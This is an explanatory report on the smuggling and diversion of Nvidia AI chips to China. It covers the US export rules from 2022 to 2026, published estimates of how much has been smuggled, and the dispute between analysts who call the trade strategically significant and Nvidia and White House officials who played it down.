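# Diversion of AI chips to China and their pooling into large computing clusters: the evidence and the dispute

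## Background: AI chips, computing clusters and the US export rules

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that can do many of the enormous number of multiplications and additions an AI model needs at the same time. Developers use these chips to train models and then to run them for users. The most sought-after ones come from the American company Nvidia. Its H100 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, and the newer B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a US government licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China, and for most of that time the government's policy has been to refuse. Some chips have gone there anyway, but people disagree about how many and about what the buyers have been able to do with them.

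Diversion means sending a controlled chip to a buyer or destination other than the one declared to the seller or the authorities. Smuggling is diversion that physically brings the chip into a country where selling it requires a licence. A server that goes missing from a warehouse in Malaysia may have been smuggled into China or diverted to an undeclared customer within Malaysia.

### How a chip reaches its user

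Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes them. Nvidia often does not sell them directly to the people who will use them. Server assemblers such as Supermicro and Dell mount the chips in servers, typically eight to a machine. An assembler may sell the servers to a distributor, which sells them to a smaller reseller, or it may sell them to a cloud firm, which keeps them and rents out time on them. The end user, who trains or runs a model, can be four or five contracts away from Nvidia.

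Each seller in this chain knows its own customer and depends on paperwork for the rest. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), models two ways smugglers exploit this. In the first, shell companies in third countries buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the second, smugglers set up a working cloud firm abroad as a front company (a firm that buys in its own name to hide the real customer), order in bulk from a server builder or the chip maker, and send part of the order to China. The second route should be harder to detect, because a visiting inspector will find a real data centre with real servers in it. Such visits are called end-use checks, and they confirm that exported goods are in the place and with the user the exporter declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security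 (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, carries out these checks along with many other duties. Its total budget in 2025 was $191 million, according to CNAS.

Sellers sometimes detect false paperwork. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, describes court records in which prosecutors accuse three men of ordering 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false certificates that named end users in Thailand. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a second order for 500 servers also failed. These are allegations about failed attempts. When an attempt succeeds, the seller has paperwork that appears valid and no particular reason to check it again. Nvidia told Gerut that its due diligence had led to prosecutions and that it provides no service or support for diverted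 systems.

### Clusters and the H100-equivalent

No single chip can train a leading AI model, so developers use fast links to join thousands of chips, or now hundreds of thousands, into a cluster that can work on one task. Training takes weeks. At each step, every chip does its share of a calculation, and the chips must exchange results before the next step can begin. If the links are slow, the chips spend much of the time waiting. Running a finished model is less demanding, because one server or a small group of servers can often handle a user's request alone. Scattered chips are therefore quite useful for running models but much less useful for training large ones.

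Aggregation means combining chips from separate, often small, purchases into one cluster or under one user's control. A user can control many chips without having them in one cluster. For example, a company with 1,000 chips in each of five cities controls 5,000 chips, but it has a 5,000-chip cluster only if it can connect them well enough to work as one.

Chips differ in speed, so a plain count of them can mislead. Analysts usually convert the count into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The research group Epoch AI bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can do per second. The tables in its *Diversion and resale* (2026) convert 400 A100s, the generation before the H100, into 126 H100-equivalents, so an A100 counts for a bit less than a third of an H100. The tables also imply that a B200 counts for about two and a half H100s. A smuggler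 who switches from H100s to B200s can therefore deliver more computing power with fewer chips. Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from different guesses about the mix of chips smuggled.

The unit measures arithmetic speed but ignores memory. An H200 and an H100 each count as one unit because their arithmetic speed is the same, although the H200 has more and faster memory. The difference matters when chips are used to run models, because memory often limits their speed.

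BIS states the limits in its rules using a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

Before October 2022 the United States mostly restricted chip-making equipment and sales to particular organisations. In 2019, for example, it put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, which names organisations to which nobody may sell controlled goods without a licence. In October 2022 BIS introduced controls on advanced chips that applied to any Chinese buyer. Its stated purpose, which Gerut quotes, was to deny China computing power that could serve military modernisation, nuclear weapons development, intelligence gathering and surveillance.

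The first version of the rule covered a chip only if it was both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought those chips under control too, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20. Epoch AI estimates that China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or around 220,000 H100-equivalents, before BIS began requiring a licence for that chip too in April 2025. The US government lifted the restriction in July 2025. By then Beijing wanted fewer American chips for its own reasons, and it then restricted H20 imports itself.

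In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world, with exceptions, including one for small orders. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, and BIS put this into a rule the next month. Until then it had applied a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 fits under both limits, but the Blackwell B200 does not. The rule also limits shipments of a product to China to half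 of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips on US soil, and requires the Chinese buyer to screen anyone who will use them remotely. Because of the testing requirement, chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan must enter the United States before going to China, and the US government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them.

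Few of these chips had reached their buyers by late 2026, mainly because Beijing restricted imports. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived in August under Chinese import licences, and that each company had to keep most of its US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and then said it had stopped shipping.

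Those last two figures are hard to reconcile. If $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, but an H200 costs several times that. Either most of the revenue falls outside that quarter or the stock in Hong Kong is smaller than reported.

The licensed trade also makes a new H200 in a mainland Chinese data centre weaker evidence of diversion. Until August 2026, such a chip had almost certainly arrived unlawfully, but now the US and Chinese governments may both have approved it. A B200 there still cannot have both approvals.

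### Where smuggling ends and renting begins

Sending a controlled chip to China without a licence breaks US law, whether the chip is shipped directly from California or shipped on from Malaysia after a lawful first sale. The second route is a re-export, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for re-exports even when it relaxed its policy on the H200.

The rules on sales to Chinese companies outside China have been less clear. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that a seller needs a licence for any customer whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) suggested that Chinese firms may have been able to buy Blackwell chips abroad without a licence before then, but officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The January rule supports the officials' position, because it already refers to maintaining a presumption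 of denial for such buyers. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out, however, that the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule left it unclear which parts of earlier guidance still applied. That uncertainty is the background to the firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a commentary on the rule BIS issued in November 2026.

Reselling a restricted chip inside China is not illegal there, as Epoch AI notes, so dealers can advertise fairly openly. The US says its export rules also cover transfers within a foreign country, so the same sale may breach US law, though a dealer in Shenzhen who never travels abroad is unlikely to be punished for it.

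Remote access, which means renting chips in another country over the internet, was legal for years. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still rent ten thousand of them in Malaysia, provided that it was not itself under sanctions and did not put them to a forbidden use. Most of the evidence about Chinese use of American chips dates from this period, and it is a mistake to count rented chips as smuggled.

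Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence from anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips knowing that they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Significant means more than 12,000,000 TPP. At 15,800 TPP per H100, that is about 760 H100s, or fewer than a hundred eight-chip servers. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole, so a customer who rents 500 chips from each of several unconnected providers would seem to stay below it.

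BIS now requires a licence for large-scale renting but has not banned it. It will judge applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and added licence requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion, four of them in Southeast Asia. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements contestable, so there may be litigation over deals that both sides thought lawful when they signed them. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that the House of Representatives has also passed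 a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

### Why the evidence is about China

The rules refer to Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau. China is on the list, and for export purposes that includes Hong Kong. The January rule requires applicants to disclose remote users connected with Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Under nearly all of these provisions, the location of a company's headquarters matters as well as the location of the chip.

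The cases, however, almost all involve China. Demand explains much of this. China has many companies that train large models, and CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed exclusively there by 2025 for which the hardware was known, only two had used Chinese chips. Gerut contrasts the advanced processors that go to China with what Russia's smuggling networks mostly seek, the cheap, ordinary microcontrollers that turn up in Russian missiles and are very hard to control because so many are made. The pattern also reflects where investigators look. A lawyer who specialises in such cases told Gerut that anything linked to China is the top priority for enforcement, so smuggling to other countries may be more common than the lack of cases suggests.

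### What people disagree about

The number of AI chips diverted to China is known only from estimates. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 in 2024, but thought that anything from 10,000 to several hundred thousand was possible. Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Both organizations start from known cases and guess the detection rate, which is the share of all diverted chips that investigators or reporters have learned of.

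Even a reliable estimate of how many chips have been diverted to China would not show whether they are in a few large clusters or hundreds of small server rooms, or who uses them. A leading AI company, a university, a military laboratory and a firm that rents out servers by the hour may all buy from the same dealer, and the security argument for the controls is much stronger for some of these buyers than for others.

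People who accept the same estimate of the amount smuggled can still disagree about whether it matters. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the AI computing power in China and about 3 per cent of the world's. The first figure will alarm people who ask how much the chips add to what Chinese developers would otherwise have, while those who ask whether the chips let China match the United States in total computing power will point to the second. Neither figure is much help to someone whose chief worry is a weapons laboratory that needs only a few hundred chips.

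## The case that diversion is large and strategically important

People who think diversion is large argue mainly from motive and opportunity. Chinese developers want more computing power than they can buy lawfully or get from Chinese chipmakers. American chips sell in China for enough to make smuggling profitable, and BIS has only a handful of officers in Asia to catch smugglers. They therefore expect a large flow, and think the cases that reporters and prosecutors have found are probably a sample of something much bigger.

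Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist make this argument in their papers for CNAS, and Epoch AI based part of its estimate on their model. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces illicit trade through public records, reached a similar conclusion from Chinese procurement notices and shipping data. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models and competes with Chinese AI companies, took the same position in April 2025, when it asked for more funding for export enforcement and described smuggling operations worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Senators of both parties have since taken this position too.

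### Why Chinese developers want the chips

According to CNAS, the best banned chip in mid-2025 was about seven times as good for training as the best chip Nvidia could lawfully sell to China, and two or three times as good as the best Chinese chip. The January 2026 rule narrowed the gap between banned and legal chips by allowing sales of the H200. Nvidia's lead over Chinese chips seems to have widened. David Feith of the Hudson Institute puts its lead over Huawei at five to eight times and thinks it could reach 17 times by 2027.

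Huawei also makes few chips. Feith cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. If a B300 is worth about two and a half H100s, as a B200 is, Huawei's output would equal 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of 480,000 H100s into China in 2025. If both estimates are about right, smugglers added more to China's supply in 2025 than Huawei, its leading chip company, will add in 2026. This is the main reason for thinking the trade matters strategically.

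When the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models, V3 and R1, around the start of 2025, many commentators concluded that a shortage of chips does not hold developers back. CNAS replies that DeepSeek trained both on H800s bought before the October 2023 rule, and that these chips are only 10 to 30 per cent slower than the versions sold elsewhere. The models are therefore little evidence of what a developer can do without such chips. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

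There is good evidence that Chinese companies prefer American chips, and more of these chips would probably have produced better Chinese models. But the demand did not necessarily go to smugglers, because for most of this period a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chips abroad.

### What smugglers earn and what they risk

The evidence on prices is mixed. Epoch AI says that smuggled servers can resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. CNAS, summarising press investigations from 2024, found that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. In one order reported by The Information, a Chinese company agreed to pay $120 million for about 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 each. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) had assumed a price of $40,000 for a controlled chip, which would make the premium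 about 25 per cent.

Both findings could be right. A broker who buys at the manufacturer's price may nearly double their money, while the final customer pays only a little more than an American would pay a reseller during a shortage. The source notes to CNAS's 2025 paper also include a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low prices weaken the claim that smuggling is exceptionally profitable, but prices would also be low if smugglers could easily meet demand.

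Chinese law lets people import and resell banned chips, as Jordan Schneider points out in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, so the legal risk falls mainly on people who buy and ship the chips outside China. CNAS notes that they can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS also estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double BIS's 2024 budget for all export enforcement.

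That comparison is between smugglers' profits and an agency's budget, so it does not show how likely smugglers are to be punished. CNAS goes further and says that smugglers can probably spend more than fifteen times as much as BIS spends on the AI chip controls. This figure depends on the estimated volume of smuggling, so it cannot also be evidence that the volume is large. The legal penalties are heavy, and CNAS thinks that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to fines of more than $200 million. But nobody has measured how often smugglers are punished, and the belief that they rarely are comes largely from evidence about other goods. For example, the value of American chips that went from China and Hong Kong to Russia despite sanctions rose from $51 million in 2021 to about $570 million in 2022.

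Honest sellers have limited reason to look closely at their customers. An exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil fines without proving that a company knew of a violation, but it is reportedly reluctant to do so. CNAS concludes that the law rewards companies for knowing as little as possible about who ends up with their chips. Nvidia has said that illicit trade would be a burden on its business.

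### How much enforcement BIS can do

BIS's budget is likely to grow. A spending bill that Congress has not enacted would give the agency more than twice its 2025 budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| Measure | Figure | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total BIS budget | $191 million | 2025 | CNAS |
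| White House budget request for BIS | $313 million | Fiscal 2026 | CNAS |
| Senate committee's bill | $414.2 million | Fiscal 2027 | Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans |
| BIS budget for export enforcement | $55 million | 2024 | CNAS |
| Export control officers in East, South and Southeast Asia | 6 | 2025 | CNAS |
| Officers covering Southeast Asia and Australasia | 1 | 2025 | CNAS |
| Mandarin speakers on the BIS staff | 2 | May 2024 | CNAS |
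| End-use checks on all kinds of goods | About 1,000 | 2021 | CNAS |

The only officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia investigates violations, inspects sites and deals with local companies. That territory includes Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, the four Southeast Asian countries that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) singled out in its November 2026 rule. In China, Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS may investigate.

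The staffing figures are a year or two old, and BIS has changed its priorities since. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, says the agency now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, agrees that enforcement has increased but says that chips are still getting past export controls.

In a 2023 paper, CNAS calculated how many random checks would be enough to detect smuggled chips. In each check, an inspector picks a chip at random from a list and asks to see it. If smugglers have taken N chips out of a world stock of S, each check has an N/S chance of picking a missing chip, and the chance that n checks all fail to find one is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. If 10,000 chips are missing out of a million, 229 checks reduce that chance to 10 per cent. Doing this every six months takes about 460 checks a year, nearly half of all the checks BIS made in 2021.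 With 10 million chips in the world, CNAS put the yearly number at about 5,000.

A larger flow would be easier to detect, however. If 100,000 chips were missing out of 10 million, the share would again be one in a hundred, and 229 checks would be enough. BIS could therefore use a few hundred random inspections to test the claim that smugglers have taken hundreds of thousands of chips, if it had a list to sample from. CNAS wrote in 2023 that BIS had no reliable way of knowing where the chips were supposed to be, so it proposed a registry.

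### From known cases to a hidden flow

People who argue that diversion is large treat the known cases as a sample of a larger flow, because motive and weak policing alone do not prove that one exists. This inference is the most uncertain step in their argument.

C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, for $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. It also found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", because it counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and its government records covered only six months. These are good reasons to think the counts are too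 low, but the records do not show how much is missing, and a small flow would also produce small counts. Epoch AI estimates the detection rate at about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other evidence does not depend on anyone being caught. The CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, though they warn that some were probably fake. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because the imports break no Chinese law and a smuggler would have a reason to mislead Malaysian customs but not Chinese customs. However, two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port,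 and Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) notes that in the alleged cases, a little-known company typically orders and receives far more chips than it has any clear use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. If sellers accepted orders like these, it is reasonable to suspect that they also accepted less conspicuous ones.

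The agreement among researchers is weaker support than it may appear because some of their work is connected. Grunewald co-wrote both the 2023 and 2025 CNAS papers, and Epoch AI follows CNAS on the number of dealers and thanks both Grunewald and Fist for feedback. The trade data and the C4ADS records are more independent, but neither gives a total for all smuggling.

### The 2023 forecast

Some researchers anticipated large-scale smuggling before most of the evidence appeared. Grunewald and Aird (2023), in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examined how it might work, although they believed smuggling was still limited. Later that month, CNAS guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023.

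China already had more restricted chips than that. In June, CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023) had repeated a report of 40,000 to 50,000. The figures are compatible if Chinese companies bought most of those chips before the October 2022 ban.

CNAS expected the small trade of 2023 to grow because the Chinese state, companies and armed forces would all want more AI. It also expected chips outside China to keep improving while the legal limit stayed fixed, and smugglers to have more chances to divert controlled chips as the number worldwide grew. It thought there was a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 smuggled chips would reach China in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort.

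In 2023, reporters found people selling tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s that could have come from stockpiles. In 2024, they found brokers handling hundreds or thousands, mostly H100s. Nvidia launched the H100 in March 2023, after the controls began, so these could not have been stockpiled beforehand. The Financial Times then reported that more than $1 billion of chips were smuggled between April and July 2025, including many of the newer Blackwells. Epoch AI concludes that the CNAS prediction "appears to have been borne out".

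The 2023 forecast was right about the direction. Some of the increase in reports may come from more journalists looking, but that would not easily explain the change in chip models and order sizes. The forecast was much less precise about scale. CNAS's simulations ranged from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year, which almost any outcome would have fit, and its later central estimate for 2024 is about eleven times the 12,500 to which it had given even odds. Part of the growth in 2025 also came from something the 2023 paper did not list, the halt to H20 sales that April, which left buyers who had been content with a legal chip to look elsewhere.

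### Why they think it matters

In 2023 CNAS wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. Training a leading general-purpose model then took thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and CNAS worried about models that could help design biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks on their own. The low end of CNAS's range for chips smuggled in 2024, 10,000, is far above that limit.

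The largest clusters have since grown a great deal. Tavenner compares an estimated total of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026. So the argument now depends more on how much smuggling adds to China's total computing power. CNAS's median estimate was that smuggled chips supplied only 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent. Epoch AI's later estimate of a third of China's total computing power makes a stronger case. Grunewald's figure is almost half, but it includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, many of them lawfully.

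The view has support from both parties in Congress. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in October 2025 that diversion through Malaysia weakened American leadership in AI and helped China's industry grow (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). On 3 December 2026 the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, spoke of a race that the country must not lose and objected to remote access as well as smuggling (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was more concerned about the Chinese military using American technology against the United States, and accused Huang of raising profits at the expense of national security. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, wanted to subpoena Nvidia's board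 (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

Huang told the committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Grunewald writes that Huang had insisted for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. His admission makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but does not show how much there is. Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its records on the matter, which researchers might eventually use to replace some of their guesses with counts.

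## The case that the threat is speculative or exaggerated

Sceptics argue that there is no evidence of chip smuggling, that it happens on too small a scale to matter, or that smuggled chips are of little use because nobody can run a large data centre for long without the maker's support. Nvidia has made all three claims at different times. Its main allies in government have been David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Both have argued that people worry too much about smuggling.

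One proven case is enough to show that diversion happens. Judging whether it matters requires an estimate of how many chips have been diverted, and judging whether the chips are useful requires evidence of what the buyers have done with them. Evidence that settles one of these questions therefore often doesn't settle the others.

### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Nvidia's denial was a response to Anthropic, which on 30 April 2025 called for strict export controls and wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips with live lobsters. A spokesperson for Nvidia replied that American firms should not "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in this way (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*). Nvidia was answering the weakest part of Anthropic's case. The same passage, which TechPowerUp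 (2025) reproduces, also refers to much larger documented cases, which Nvidia did not address in the reply Nolan quotes.

Huang went further on 17 May, when he told Bloomberg in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". His reasons were that the systems were too big to smuggle easily and that customers monitored themselves because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*).

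Huang's denial was hard to defend even when he made it. Early in 2025, Singapore authorities had raided more than 20 places and charged three people over false paperwork for Nvidia chips headed for China, according to a letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026). Quartz puts the value of the servers at $390 million. The charges don't prove diversion, but they are some evidence of it. Huang may have meant only that Nvidia could not trace any particular chip to China, which could be true simply because the company had not looked.

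His point about self-interest has some merit. A large cloud company would lose far more if Nvidia stopped supplying it than it could earn from one illegal resale, but a shell company set up for a single order has nothing comparable to lose. And in March 2026 US prosecutors accused Wally Liaw, who had a great deal to lose as a co-founder of the server assembler Supermicro, of conspiring with two others to divert about $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty.

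The US government contradicted Huang within a month. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, confirmed to a House subcommittee that diversion attempts were frequent, according to Nimitz Tech's summary of the hearing, *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). Quartz quotes him as telling lawmakers that year, "It's happening," and "It's a fact." The summary supports a weaker claim than the quotation does, because attempts can fail. Kessler later said he feared that the smuggling BIS caught was "just the tip of the iceberg". David Peters, the assistant secretary in charge of export enforcement, also testified that smuggling was going on. The letter from Senator Cotton's office quotes both men.

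### The two-ton rack

Huang's other reason for disbelief was the weight of the hardware. "The Grace Blackwell system is nearly two tons", he said in the May interview, so nobody would be carrying one off in a backpack. Grace Blackwell is a rack that Nvidia sells as a single machine, with up to 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

Sacks made the same argument in Washington the week Kessler testified. Alper (2025), in *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, quotes him describing server racks eight feet tall that "don't walk out doors" and saying it was very easy to verify that they were in the right place. On 30 July, Kratsios said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that the chips were not like "a bag of diamonds" and that nobody was going to put such a rack on a forklift or back it into a truck. Combs (2025), in *AI chip smuggling 'gets more airtime than it should'*,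 reports that he thought smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should".

But heavy equipment normally reaches a data centre by truck and forklift, so weight alone would not stop smugglers. Weight would matter if they had to carry the machines out of a guarded building, which is roughly how Sacks pictured it. In the routes that CNAS describes, the smuggler buys the servers, uses deceptive paperwork, and has a freight company deliver them to an address the smuggler has chosen.

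Many restricted chips ship in ordinary eight-chip servers rather than in these racks. At the same weight per chip as the rack, such a server would weigh about 200 kilograms, which a warehouse worker can move with a pallet truck. The order for 2,400 H100s that The Information reported would have filled 300 of these servers, which at that ratio would weigh about 60 tonnes, or a few lorry loads.

Sacks's argument about verification was stronger. An inspector who knows the address and has permission to enter can easily find a machine of that size. But BIS has few officers in Asia to make these visits, and an inspector also has to be sure that the machines are the right ones. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that the defendants used heat guns to swap serial numbers and set out dummy servers to fool auditors, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres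 are a dead end* (2026).

The officials were probably confident partly because of the sales they had in mind. Both were defending exports to allies and partners, including a plan for a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi whose location and owners would be publicly known. In March 2026 Sacks recalled critics who had claimed that selling a chip to the United Arab Emirates was like selling it to China and that buyers in the Emirates would divert every one (Combs, 2026, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*). Sacks may well be right about the Emirates, but the cases in the letter from Senator Cotton's office involve Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and evidence that a giant campus in the Gulf is secure would be of little use in judging a small reseller in Bangkok.

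### A flow too small to matter

Kratsios's claim that smuggling got too much airtime is a judgement of proportion, which needs some idea of the total to support it. He offered a different reason for calm. He said the thing to fear most was a large training run for a sophisticated model, and that such runs are "actually pretty easy to flag". That is plausible for a data centre abroad whose operator has agreed to check its customers, but not for a cluster inside China, where the operator has no reason to report anything to Washington. Kratsios also said at the same event that the most advanced chips must stay under export control and out of China, according to the transcript in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025).

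Nvidia made the claim about scale most directly in October 2026, when it called chip smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. It was responding to Lava, an Israeli security firm, which said it had found 32 B300 chips in the company's network. Thirty-two chips would fill four servers, which is not a strategically significant quantity. Whether smuggling as a whole is small depends on what total it is compared with.

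The alleged smuggling in the Supermicro case looks small or large depending on what it is compared with. The $2.5 billion of servers in the indictment equals a little over 1 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its 2026 financial year, which was $216 billion according to The Next Web, but about an eighth of the $19 billion that came from China and Hong Kong. (Both shares are somewhat too high, because the price of a server includes parts that Nvidia does not make.) In Epoch AI's central estimates, smuggled chips likewise make up a far larger share of China's computing power than of the world's. A shareholder could reasonably call the trade trivial, but that is much harder to argue when the question is what China gains.

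The best support for the view that the flow is small comes from CNAS, although CNAS does not hold that view. Its lowest estimate for 2024 is that smuggled chips supplied only 1 per cent of the training capacity that China acquired. CNAS's best guess is far higher, but it did not rule out the lower figure.

Recent prices also suggest that enforcement limits how many chips smugglers can bring in. Smuggled chips cost only slightly more than legal ones in 2024, but by June 2026 a crackdown in the United States and Taiwan had pushed the price of a B300 server in China to about $1 million, nearly double the American list price, according to The Next Web. If smugglers could easily meet demand, competition among them would probably have kept the price lower. The supply could still be large, however.

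Few independent analysts have argued that the flow is negligible. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, comes fairly close. He told a House hearing that the United States had successfully restricted China's access to the most advanced chips, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025). But the hearing was mainly about chip-making, and his remark is compatible with a good deal of smuggling, since China could be short of advanced chips and still get many of those it has from smugglers.

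When it applied for export licences, Nvidia told the US government that the Chinese military was unlikely to depend on American technology, and Huang defended that position before the Senate in December 2026. This is a reasonable guess about a military that expects sanctions. But most of the Chinese institutions that C4ADS found buying restricted chips had ties to the government and the defence industry. Their 56 chips are too few to amount to dependence, but a weapons laboratory could still do useful work with them.

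### Chips without the maker's support

Nvidia changed its emphasis after the Supermicro charges. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that diverting computers to China was "a losing proposition across the board", because Nvidia does not service or support them and enforcement is "rigorous and effective". Tom's Hardware's *After $2.5 billion Supermicro smuggling bust, Nvidia CEO urges company to fix* reports that Huang later urged Supermicro to improve its compliance and said that Nvidia insisted on it from its partners. On 24 June 2026 he told shareholders that building data centres from smuggled products was a dead end. He said such a data centre is a "massive integrated system" that needs trusted hardware, software and networking as well as continuing support.

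An argument that smugglers are wasting their money assumes that smugglers exist, whereas Nvidia had said publicly a year earlier that nobody had any evidence of them.

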